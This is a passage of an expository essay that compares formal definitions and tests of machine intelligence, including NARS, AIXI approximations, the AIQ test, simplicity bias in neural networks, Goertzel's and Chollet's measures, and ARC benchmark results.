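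Wang has been developing a system based on these principles, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), since the 1990s. It attaches two numbers to each belief. The *frequency* is the proportion of the evidence that supports the belief. The *confidence* increases with the amount of evidence, and with the usual setting it is w/(w + 1) for w pieces of evidence.

Suppose NARS has seen ten swans and eight were white. Its belief that swans are white has a frequency of 0.8 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. If it then learns of ten other swans, only one of them white, it pools the evidence. The frequency falls to 9/20, or 0.45, and the confidence rises to 20/21, or about 0.95. Confidence never reaches 1, so further evidence can always change the frequency.

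NARS can't consider all its stored beliefs before answering a question. It gives each task and belief a priority, spends more time on those with high priority, and eventually deletes some of the others. It reports the best answer it has found so far and may improve on it later if it has time. It can therefore give different answers to the same question, depending on what else it is doing.

Wang judges such a system by how well it uses its experience within these limits, not by how often its answers turn out to be right. If every swan so far has been white, it is right to expect the next one to be white, even if it turns out to be black. He also distinguishes intelligence from skill. A program that solves many problems but never learns has no intelligence by this definition, while a new system that learns well can be intelligent before it is good at anything.

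### Does an ideal without limits help?

Wang mainly criticizes AIXI for removing the limits that make intelligence necessary. An agent that can compare every plan under every hypothesis never has to decide what to think about, a decision Wang considers central to intelligence. He also rejects the idea that limited agents should be designed by approximating an unlimited one. This objection clearly applies to AIXItl, which gets its guarantee by running every short program.

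Hutter's general defence of his approach answers part of this. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has precisely defined those problems. AIXI also begins with hardly any knowledge of its environment, so it meets half of Wang's condition. Hutter separates the amount of experience an agent needs from the amount of computation, which he considers a key insight. The theory deals with experience, and he says it reduces the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions". He adds that a formal theory can be a great step forward even if no computer can carry it out.

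This is a good reason to study AIXI, but it doesn't show that a limited agent should resemble it. Hutter gives the example of a message encrypted with a public key that is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can read the message. A short program can find them by trying all the possibilities, so AIXI would need very little experience to decrypt such messages. AIXItl could also do it in theory, but Hutter says that no practical amount of preparation would be enough. An agent with an ordinary computer should plan on the basis that it can't read the message, so its best policy isn't a rough version of AIXI's. It might, for instance, pay someone for the key, which would be a waste of money for AIXI.

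### What Wang's definition claims

The no-free-lunch theorems apply to NARS as they do to any other learner. A reversed version of NARS, which predicts the opposite of whatever its evidence supports, would predict a black swan after seeing ten white ones. If all sequences of black and white swans are equally likely, both systems will be right half the time on average. NARS is also a program, so some computable sequence contradicts its prediction at every step.

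Neither result refutes Wang's definition. The theorems compare how often learners succeed, but his definition doesn't require a more intelligent system to succeed more often. By his standard, NARS is more intelligent than the reversed version because it adapts to its experience, whether or not this leads to more correct predictions.

This position is consistent, but it makes the definition less useful for some purposes. The definition doesn't provide a score for comparing systems, which was one of Hutter's reasons for wanting a formal definition. It also doesn't explain why anyone should want an intelligent system. The natural explanation is that systems that adapt to the past usually do better in the future, but this is a claim about success, and it is true only if the future tends to resemble the past. It therefore requires the same kind of assumption as Hutter's weights.

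It is also unclear what adapting to experience requires in a particular case. Suppose a system has seen ten white swans, all in Europe, and has to predict the colour of a swan in Australia. If it has a term for "white", it will probably predict white. If it has a single term for "white in Europe and black in Australia", the same ten swans support the belief that this term describes all swans, with the same frequency of 1 and confidence of 10/11. It will then predict black. Two systems with these different vocabularies would disagree even though both followed their evidence.

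## What approximations and trained networks show

A learner that just prefers simple hypotheses may solve many or few of the problems people care about, depending on what the world is like, so no theorem can settle how many. Researchers have therefore built such learners and tried them on problems that have little in common. The experiments range from an agent that played small games in 2009 to today's large language models.

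### One agent and nine games

AIXI averages over every program and considers every possible future. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues replaced both steps with methods an ordinary computer can run. They called the result the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI.

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) describes an agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, that records its history as a string of bits and predicts the next bit with *context trees* instead of programs. The simplest tree only counts how often 0 and 1 have come up. A tree with one branching point keeps separate counts for what followed a 0 and what followed a 1, and larger trees look further back. The agent's prior penalises large trees. When trees can look back at most two bits, the simplest of the five possible trees has a weight of 1/2 and the other four have 1/8 each. When they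 can look back up to five bits, there are 458,330 possible trees. A recursive formula still averages over all of them exactly, and the time it takes grows only in proportion to the number of bits.

The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search. It samples hundreds or thousands of possible futures from its model and devotes more of them to actions that have done well in earlier samples.

In Tiger, one of the test games, the agent starts without the rules, sees only bits, and has to work out how to play. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. Opening the right door earns 10 points and opening the wrong one loses 100. The agent can also give up 1 point to listen, which reveals the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. Acting on one report loses 6.5 points on average, but acting on two reports that agree earns about 6.7.

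Veness and colleagues compared the agent with two other general learning algorithms on eight small games. It matched or beat both, and it came close to the best possible score on every game if it had enough experience and computing time. The amounts it needed varied widely:

| Game | Steps of experience | Simulated futures per action | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
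| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

Most of these games mainly tested prediction. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a cruder planner, the scores hardly changed on most games. The exception was a version of Tiger, where the average reward per step fell from 3.97 to −0.97. In that version, the agent must listen while sitting and then stand up before it can open a door.

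The ninth game was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states. The agent could see only the walls around it, any food or ghosts in its direct line of sight, and whether there was food nearby. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with nothing in sight. One reason may be that its trees could look back only 96 bits, which is fewer than four steps of the game at 26 bits each. Nobody knows the best possible score, so we can't tell how close the agent came.

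These results show that one prior over context trees is enough for several small games. They are much weaker evidence about a prior over all programs. Suppose a light flashes once every 200 steps and the agent records one bit per step. A very short program describes this pattern, but a tree limited to the last 96 bits usually has only 0s as input, which isn't enough to predict the next flash. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound. For each game, they also chose the agent's memory length, how far ahead it planned and how much it explored, so part of the inductive bias came from those choices.

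The approach has not scaled up since. Genewein and colleagues say that practical algorithms based on AIXI remain elusive and that Hutter's theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. In the most recent experiment, which was also small, Kim and Lee combined context trees with AIQI, their agent that predicts only its own rewards, and tested it on rock-paper-scissors, three-card poker and a 4 × 4 grid. It did better than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time. But AIQI acts much faster because it doesn't plan, so it had 100,000 steps of experience in each game while MC-AIXI-CTW had 10,000. On the grid, Kim and Lee also cut MC-AIXI-CTW's search to 40 simulated futures per action. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation, so their result is about how much computation the agents need.

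### A test made of random programs

Nine games that researchers picked are a poor sample of all computable environments, which is what the Legg–Hutter measure Υ covers. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated Υ by picking environments at random. They called the estimate the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. The test works as follows:

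1. Write random symbols in a simple programming language until the symbol that ends a program comes up.
2. Discard the program if it needs more than 1,000 computing steps in any cycle, or if it never reads the agent's actions or never writes any output.
3. Let the agent interact with the program for a fixed number of cycles, with rewards between −100 and 100.
4. Repeat this for about 10,000 programs and average the rewards.

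Short programs are sampled more often than long ones, so the average needs no weights. Each program runs twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves the same way both times, so its expected score is zero. An agent must therefore learn from its rewards to get a positive AIQ.

In runs of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness expected. An agent that acted at random scored zero. An agent that ignored its observations and chose the action with the highest average reward so far scored higher. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, did better still. MC-AIXI-CTW scored highest, but it lost its advantage in shorter runs because its model takes longer to learn, so the ranking depends on the length of the test, as it does for the steady agent and the explorer.

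Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with eight instructions, and added a ninth that produces random symbols. They point out that a language built around lists would favour environments with lists, and one built around logic would favour environments with logical rules. To see how much such choices matter, they varied the number of possible symbols from 2 to 20 and swapped the order in which programs output observations and rewards, but the results were qualitatively the same.

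This is weak evidence that the choice of language doesn't matter. The changes were tiny compared with the machines constructed by Hibbard and by Leike and Hutter, and all the versions were still BF. Legg and Veness call dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with Υ, and admit that their test provides only one data point. They also tuned most of the agents on the test itself, so the scores partly reflect how well each agent was tuned to BF.

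Vadinský (2018) repeated the experiment in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* and got similar scores for the simpler agents but different ones for MC-AIXI-CTW. Contrary to the original results, changing the number of actions made some difference. He concluded that the test seems reliable but is sensitive to its settings, and that it may not be complex enough, since the differences between agents were small.

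Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tested two methods of deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks with rewards. With enough training, the deep methods' best scores were about the same as Q-learning's, a method that dates from 1989. Vadinský and Zeman still consider the test useful because the methods' scores differed greatly when training was short. But a test on which deep networks have no lasting advantage probably leaves out much of what makes them useful elsewhere. Almost 40 per cent of the environments in Legg and Veness's sample had programs of ten symbols or fewer.

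### Simplicity in neural networks

Neural networks have been far more successful than approximations of AIXI, though nobody designed them to prefer short programs. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that the networks have this preference anyway. They think it lets one kind of model work in many fields, because real data have low Kolmogorov complexity.

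Any compressed version of a dataset gives an upper limit on its Kolmogorov complexity. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in a dataset. The more probability a network gives to the correct labels, the fewer bits it takes to store them:

total bits ≈ sum of log₂(1/probability of each correct label) + size of the compressed network.

For example, listing 100,000 labels of two equally common kinds takes 100,000 bits. If a network gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, encoding the labels using its predictions takes about 0.15 bits per label, or about 15,200 bits in all. If describing the network takes another 20,000 bits, the total is about 35,000. By the counting argument for coin tosses, fewer than one in 2^64,000 possible lists of labels has a description this short.

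Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of two image datasets and of most of the tabular datasets they tried. This is strong evidence that the labels did not come from anything like a uniform distribution. But people usually collect and publish data because they expect to find a pattern, so the result doesn't show how common patterns are in the world.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a network's bias is useful outside the field it was designed for. Convolutional networks are designed for images, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers turned each row of a table into an image with one pixel per column, so whether two pixels were neighbours meant nothing. The networks still made good predictions for new rows, in tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages.

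A standard theorem helps to explain this. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the length in bits of the compressed network and n is the number of training examples. If K is 2,000 and n is 100,000, then with 99 per cent probability the error on new data is at most about 8 percentage points higher than on the training data. On the tables, limits of this kind accounted for most of the networks' performance. The theorem assumes that the new data come from the same source as the training data. It also doesn't show that a convolutional network is the best choice for tables, and a method designed for them might do better.

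In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, on number sequences generated from short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i generates a sequence that starts 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as the length of the sequence's shortest formula increased, much as it does under the universal prior. The largest version of GPT-3 gave simple sequences higher probability than the smaller versions did.

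GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained copies of an older model, GPT-2, with random settings. Each copy produced a string of ten bits. Strings that repeat a short pattern, such as 0000000000 or 0101010101, came up exponentially more often than strings without one. Training made the preference stronger.

These untrained networks can predict the next bit of a repetitive string better than chance. Averaged over all 1,024 strings of ten bits, their accuracy is exactly one half, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires. The experiment measured complexity only by the length of the repeating pattern, so a string with a 1 at every square-numbered position would have counted as complex, even though a short program can generate it. The experiment therefore shows only that untrained networks are biased toward repetition, which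 is a much narrower tendency than a preference for short programs.

Goldblum and colleagues also dispute the common view that an expert must choose a suitable model for each problem. They calculate that if cross-validation is used to choose among 100 million models with only 20,000 examples set aside, the chosen model's error on new data will very probably be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. This doesn't contradict Wolpert's result about cross-validation, because if the labels were random, the estimate would still be accurate but every model would be about as good as guessing.

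One experiment combined two image networks into a single learner. The smaller network does better on small image collections and the larger one on big collections. A penalty favoured the smaller network unless the data justified using the larger one, and the combined learner did well on both small and large collections. So a person doesn't have to choose between the two networks for each new dataset, though people still designed both.

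GPT-2 and GPT-3 are now far out of date. Genewein and colleagues list what AI systems had done by 2026, including writing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. These results make it hard to argue that different kinds of problems need separately designed learners. They don't show that a preference for simplicity explains the systems' success, because the systems also learned from vast amounts of human writing about such problems.

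### Does pretraining approximate universal prediction?

Genewein and colleagues suggest a link between large language models and Solomonoff's predictor. In *pretraining*, the main stage of building such a model, a network learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Developers adjust the network to minimise its logarithmic loss, which is also the number of bits needed to compress the text using its predictions, so pretraining is a search for a good compressor.

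The best compressor depends on where the data come from. Suppose a network is trained on a vast number of outputs from the toy machine, which writes endless 1s with probability 1/4 and random bits with probability 3/4. Among the outputs that begin with ten 1s, about 99.85 per cent continue with another 1. The network minimises its loss by predicting this frequency, which is what Bayes' rule gives for the mixture of the two hypotheses. It doesn't need to list the hypotheses or update their probabilities, because it learned the prediction during training. Researchers call this *amortised* Bayesian prediction.

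If we replace the toy machine with a universal one, the ideal network would make the same predictions as the universal prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs in 2024. Genewein and colleagues cite this work for the claim that the method could in principle reach the universal limit. They also cite another 2026 paper led by Genewein for the view that pretraining on internet data approximates universal compression with limited resources, and that the approximation improves with scale.

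The mathematical results hold for an ideal predictor that no real network can match. Solomonoff's predictor is incomputable and a network is a program, so for every network there is a computable sequence that it fails to predict. Generating training data from random programs requires stopping the slow ones, so the resulting prior favours fast programs as well as short ones. Even when a network could represent the best predictor, training is not guaranteed to find it.

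The step from random programs to internet text is more doubtful. Suppose two patterns have equally short programs, but one is a million times as common on the internet. The universal prior gives them equal weight, while a network that minimises its loss on internet text gives the common one far more. This weighting may be more useful, as with any prior fitted to our world, but the network is then approximating the best predictor of human text rather than a universal predictor. How it treats patterns missing from the text depends on its own inductive bias.

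That bias differs from a preference for short programs in at least one known way. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does a limited amount of computation for each input, so it can't carry out many simple algorithms that would generalise well. They cite studies in which transformers failed on simple recursive problems, where solving the whole requires solving smaller versions of it. Letting a model write out its reasoning gives it more computation, but they note that it still can't run every program because it can only take a finite amount of text into account.

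Prediction is also only part of what AIXI does. Self-AIXI and AIQI suggest that a sufficiently good predictor could do most of the planning, at least in theory. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI's design would still add explicit planning to the predictor. They consider it an open question how far today's AI agents plan explicitly, or learn to when trained with rewards.

Genewein and colleagues present this as support for the conjecture that developers can take today's methods quite far towards general intelligence if networks are expressive enough and training works well enough. They call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and say that today's models still have clear limitations in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

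Experiments show that the labels of many real datasets are highly compressible and that one type of network can learn from text, images and tables. Nobody has shown that these networks succeed because they approximate the universal prior. A bias towards patterns that are common in human data would also explain their success. The two explanations differ on problems that have short programs but resemble nothing in the training data, which only an approximation of the universal prior should still learn quickly.

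## Definitions tied to a chosen range of problems

Several researchers accept that all learners perform equally well on average when all problems have equal weight. They make the choice of problems an explicit part of the definition of intelligence, rather than looking for weights that everyone must accept. For example, networks trained on human text and images may succeed mainly on the kinds of problems that people write about, and a definition can be limited to those problems if they are the ones that matter.

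### Goertzel's measures

Goertzel, who has spent decades building AI systems such as OpenCog, published a more flexible version of the Legg–Hutter measure Υ in 2010 and restated it in 2021. Legg and Hutter treat the goal as part of the environment. Goertzel gives each environment μ a weight w(μ) and each goal g a separate weight w(g | μ), which can depend on the environment. Watering the plants might have a high weight in a greenhouse and none on a submarine. The agent receives its current goal as an input, along with its observations. Its *pragmatic general intelligence* is

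Π(π) = Σ w(μ) · w(g | μ) · τ(g, μ, T) · V(π, μ, g, T)

V is the expected total reward for agent π when it pursues goal g in environment μ over the period T. τ is 1 if T is a sensible length of time for judging performance on that goal, and 0 otherwise. For example, ten seconds is long enough to judge a sprinter but not a gardener. The sum covers every combination of environment, goal and period.

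Υ is the special case in which each environment is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), the only goal is to collect the environment's own rewards, and the only period is the agent's whole life. Other weights can produce different rankings. Suppose a person scores 0.9 on two-dimensional mazes and 0.1 on four-dimensional ones, while a program scores 0.6 on both. The person has the higher Π if two-dimensional mazes get more than 62.5 per cent of the weight. Some weights still make every agent tie, so the formula doesn't answer the no-free-lunch objection until somebody chooses the weights.

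Goertzel also defines an *efficient* version, which divides by the resources the agent uses. He combines computing time, memory and energy into one number, Q, which can vary from one attempt to the next:

Π_eff(π) = Σ w(μ) · w(g | μ) · τ(g, μ, T) · V(π, μ, g, T) · E[1/Q]

where E[1/Q] is the average of 1/Q. Wang also builds limited resources into his definition of intelligence, but as a condition the system works under, not as a divisor.

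Dividing by Q means that an agent that does almost nothing but uses very few resources can outscore one that solves the problem. An agent that earns 0.9 with 100 units of resources contributes 0.009 to the sum, while one that earns 0.1 with a single unit contributes 0.1. The formula also averages reward and resources separately. Suppose an agent gives up after one unit half the time and earns nothing, and otherwise uses 100 units and earns 1. Its average reward per unit is 0.005, but the formula gives it 0.5 × 0.505, or about 0.25. Goertzel mentions an alternative that avoids both problems by treating low resource use as a further objective and not combining the objectives into one number.

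A high Π can come from a single heavily weighted task, so Goertzel measures *breadth* separately. Call each combination of environment, goal and period a context, and let p(c) be the share of the agent's efficient score that comes from context c. Then

breadth = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c)

Breadth is the entropy of the shares of an agent's score that come from each context. An agent that gets a quarter of its score from each of four contexts has a breadth of 2 bits. One that gets 97 per cent from one context and 1 per cent from each of the other three has a breadth of about 0.24 bits.

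Goertzel calls breadth largely independent of how capable the agent is. Under the formula, an agent that scores 0.01 in all four contexts is as broad as one that scores 0.9 in all of them. If an agent that scores 0.5 everywhere improves to 1 in one context, its breadth falls from 2 bits to 1.92, even though it hasn't got worse at anything. Breadth also depends on how we divide up the contexts. A program that only plays chess has a breadth of 0, but if we count chess with wooden pieces and chess with plastic pieces as two equal contexts, its breadth rises to 1 bit.

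### A test for any kind of subject

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe kept complexity-based weights but restricted the environments to make a test that people could run. Legg and Veness describe the test's aim as assessing machines and living things, even extraterrestrial ones, without bias towards humans. The test is adaptive. According to *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013), the examiner can stop it at any moment, and the result becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

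As in Legg and Veness's test, the examiner draws environments at random, and simple ones come up more often. An environment with a weight of one in a million will almost never appear in a session of a hundred draws, so in practice the test covers only environments of modest complexity.

A time limit on the environments makes the test computable and removes any environment that needs a very long calculation for each reward, such as the one that defeats AIXItl by repeating all its work. A time limit on the subject makes speed part of intelligence. AIXI would fail a test with this limit because no program can compute its actions.

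Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also exclude environments that don't distinguish between agents, such as those in which actions make no difference to the reward. Suppose half the weight belongs to environments that give every agent 0.5. Two agents that average 0.9 and 0.3 on the rest then score 0.7 and 0.4 overall. Excluding the environments that give every agent 0.5 doubles the gap between the two scores without changing their order.

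Removing traps from a test can change how agents rank. Once an agent has fallen into a permanent hell, its actions no longer affect its reward, so a rule against such situations also excludes permanent hells. Reckless exploration then does the agent little harm. An agent that tries everything could outrank a cautious one on the test and still be the first to get stuck in a world with traps.

The first prototypes, described in *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), compared AI algorithms with humans. Researchers on a related project, described in *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011), hoped to include apes. The results were disappointing, and *On the universality of cognitive tests* concludes that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly", though it does not attribute this failure to the attempt to test every kind of subject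 in the same way.

It also points out that a universal test needs the same task for everyone but a different interface for each subject, and leaves open which tasks allow this. The interface can greatly affect performance. A person who easily solves a maze drawn on paper may struggle when the same maze is given as a list of coordinates, while a program may find the list easier. Choosing a fair interface therefore requires judging what each subject finds natural, which is close to what the test was supposed to measure.

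### Chollet's measure of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) uses the no-free-lunch theorem more carefully than he did in his 2017 essay. He notes that the theorem averages over a uniform distribution, which does not describe the tasks that matter in our universe. He then argues that human intelligence would not extend even to every task in this universe.

Chollet's evidence is that people are good at problems resembling those their ancestors faced. People can find nearly the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than if they always went to the farthest remaining point. They are good at puzzles in two dimensions, much worse in three and almost helpless in four. Chollet compares this with physical fitness. People can swim the Channel and climb Everest, which evolution never prepared them for, but nobody is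 fit enough to survive on the surface of Venus.

Chollet's main lesson from the no-free-lunch theorem is that learning from data requires assumptions about the data. He regards the assumptions people are born with as the source of their ability to generalise, not as a limit on it. A measure of intelligence should therefore state its range of tasks and account for what a system knew at the start.

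A definition of intelligence should also take account of practice, because enough data can produce skill without much intelligence. A program that stores every situation it has met and copies its response to the most similar one could master any video game with unlimited play. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days reliable ways to beat it.

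Chollet separates the system that learns from the *skill program* it produces. During training, the system meets examples of a task and gets feedback. It then produces a fixed program, which has to handle new situations without further help. Skill belongs to this program, and intelligence belongs to the system that made it. His formula is

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

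The average covers the chosen range of tasks, which Chollet calls the *scope*. For each task, θ is the level of skill required and ω is how much we value reaching it. C is a *curriculum*, one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that lead to the required skill, so a system that reaches it half the time gets half the credit.

The remaining terms use Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program with the required skill, and suppose it has 1,000 bits.

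- **Priors (P)** are the share of S that the untrained system already contains. If someone who has the system's code needs 800 more bits to write down S, P is 0.2.
- **Experience (E)** is the relevant information in the training data that is new to the system, added up over all steps and divided by the length of S. If a slow learner has to see a lesson again because it didn't absorb it, the lesson counts again.
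- **Generalisation difficulty (GD)** is the share of S still missing when one has both the untrained system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. If 400 bits are missing, GD is 0.4.

Suppose ω and θ are both 1 and success is certain. A fast learner that learns the missing 800 bits without repetition has an E of 0.8 and scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4. A slow learner with an E of 1.8 scores 0.2. A third system has 950 of the 1,000 bits built in, so its P is 0.95 and its GD can't exceed 0.05. It scores at most 0.05, although its final program is just as good.

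The formula limits how high a system can score by learning from very little. If a deterministic system ends up with S itself, P + E can't be much below 1, because every bit of S must come from the system's starting state or its training. P + E can be much lower only if the system makes lucky random choices or finds a different program that works equally well.

Chollet's use of generalisation difficulty conflicts with Hutter's programme. If the simplest program that fits the training data also passes the final test, the task's generalisation difficulty is zero, and so is its score. Chollet defends this with an example in which a learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The short rule "true if positive" fits both but fails if −0.1 turns out to be "true". A longer program that stores the data and copies the label of the nearest number gets it right. He concludes that preparing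 for an uncertain future means keeping information that the simplest account of the past would discard.

That is plausible when the future differs from the past. But a system that worked out the law of gravitation from old records of the planets would get no credit if that law was the shortest program that fitted the records. Most people would call that discovery a great feat of generalisation, and it is what Solomonoff's predictor does well.

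P, E and GD are incomputable and depend on the reference machine. Chollet accepts that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge would be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems that have similar priors and can learn the same tasks, and seeing which needs the least experience to reach a fixed level of skill.

### Puzzles that assume only core knowledge

To compare machines with people in this way, one has to know what people start with. Chollet relies on the theory of Core Knowledge from developmental psychology, which describes four kinds of innate assumption:

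- **Objects and simple physics.** Objects hold together, persist over time and affect one another only by contact.
- **Agents and goals.** Some objects have intentions and pursue them efficiently.
- **Numbers.** Small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted.
- **Geometry.** Things have distances, directions, insides and outsides.

He admits that psychologists have not settled the exact list. He also notes that humans share most of these assumptions with other animals, especially primates, so a test based on them is less specific to humans than it sounds.

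Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by completing a symmetrical pattern. The solver then gets a new first grid and has three attempts to produce the second exactly. He kept 200 puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

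The examples in an ARC puzzle don't determine the answer on their own, just as 2, 4, 6, 8 doesn't determine the next number. People agree on an answer because they see objects and symmetry. ARC is designed to hold priors and experience fixed, and its score is a count of puzzles solved, not a calculation of Chollet's formula.

ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests and has produced two harder versions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the original private puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, one of the harder versions, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved. Each puzzle is therefore solvable by people without training, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

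*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system uses on each level with the number people need when they first play the game (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A system scores 100 per cent if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. This measure is closer to Chollet's idea of learning efficiency than a count of solved puzzles is.

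Scores rose quickly in 2026, but they depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness had lowered its model's scores by discarding the model's earlier reasoning.

| Model | Games | Harness | Score | Verified by ARC Prize |
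|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | semi-private | official | 7.78% | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | Schema, by Zeng and colleagues | 95.35% | no |
| GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | Standard | 62.7% | yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | yes |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a later model had reached 100 per cent. That would be a gain of 0.1 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra's Provider Adapter score, or 37.3 points over its Standard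 score.

A harness can supply memory or ideas about how to play. Schema makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. In Chollet's terms, this human-designed method is part of the system's priors. Developers can also see the public games, so high scores on them don't meet his condition that neither the system nor its makers know the tasks in advance.

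ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said in OpenAI's launch announcement that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. ARC Prize doesn't take this as proof of general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize notes that the games are closed and deterministic, and so lack the open-ended complexity of the real world.

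Another reason for caution is that, according to Chollet's 2019 paper, nobody should use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Large language models already have vast knowledge of language, mathematics and games. Their scores show that they can learn these new games in very few actions, which is a substantial achievement, but the scores do not show how much of that efficiency comes from prior knowledge. Chollet's formula would count this knowledge in the denominator.

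### Who chooses the range?

Whoever chooses the range of problems can decide the result in advance, as the two kinds of maze show, and a range chosen by people will probably favour people. In response, Goertzel recommends no particular weights. He thinks intelligence is open-ended and has no single numerical measure, and he suggests looking at other qualities, such as growth, alongside success at goals. He also warns that theories based on the few kinds of mind we have studied may fit those minds too closely. Leaving the weights open avoids a human bias in the definition, but two people who prefer different weights have no way to settle which agent is more intelligent.

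Hernández-Orallo and Dowe try to avoid human bias by sampling environments according to their complexity, but this method is only as neutral as the reference machine and the interfaces.

Chollet accepts the charge but says a human-centred frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". He argues that people wouldn't recognise a system as intelligent if its abilities had nothing in common with theirs, and that human tasks are the only range anyone can currently assess meaningfully. Goldfeder and colleagues choose a similar range for similar reasons. Chollet adds that a machine could still surpass humans by learning the same tasks more efficiently or by learning a wider range of tasks, and he doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiency,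 but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

The no-free-lunch theorem supports only part of Chollet's conclusion. It shows that a useful measure needs unequal weights, but Legg and Hutter's weights are also unequal, and they are defined without reference to humans. His stronger argument is the practical one that people can write human tasks, check the answers and find volunteers to compare with machines. But a machine that mastered four-dimensional mazes after a minute's practice would get no credit for it under his formula if people placed no value on such mazes.
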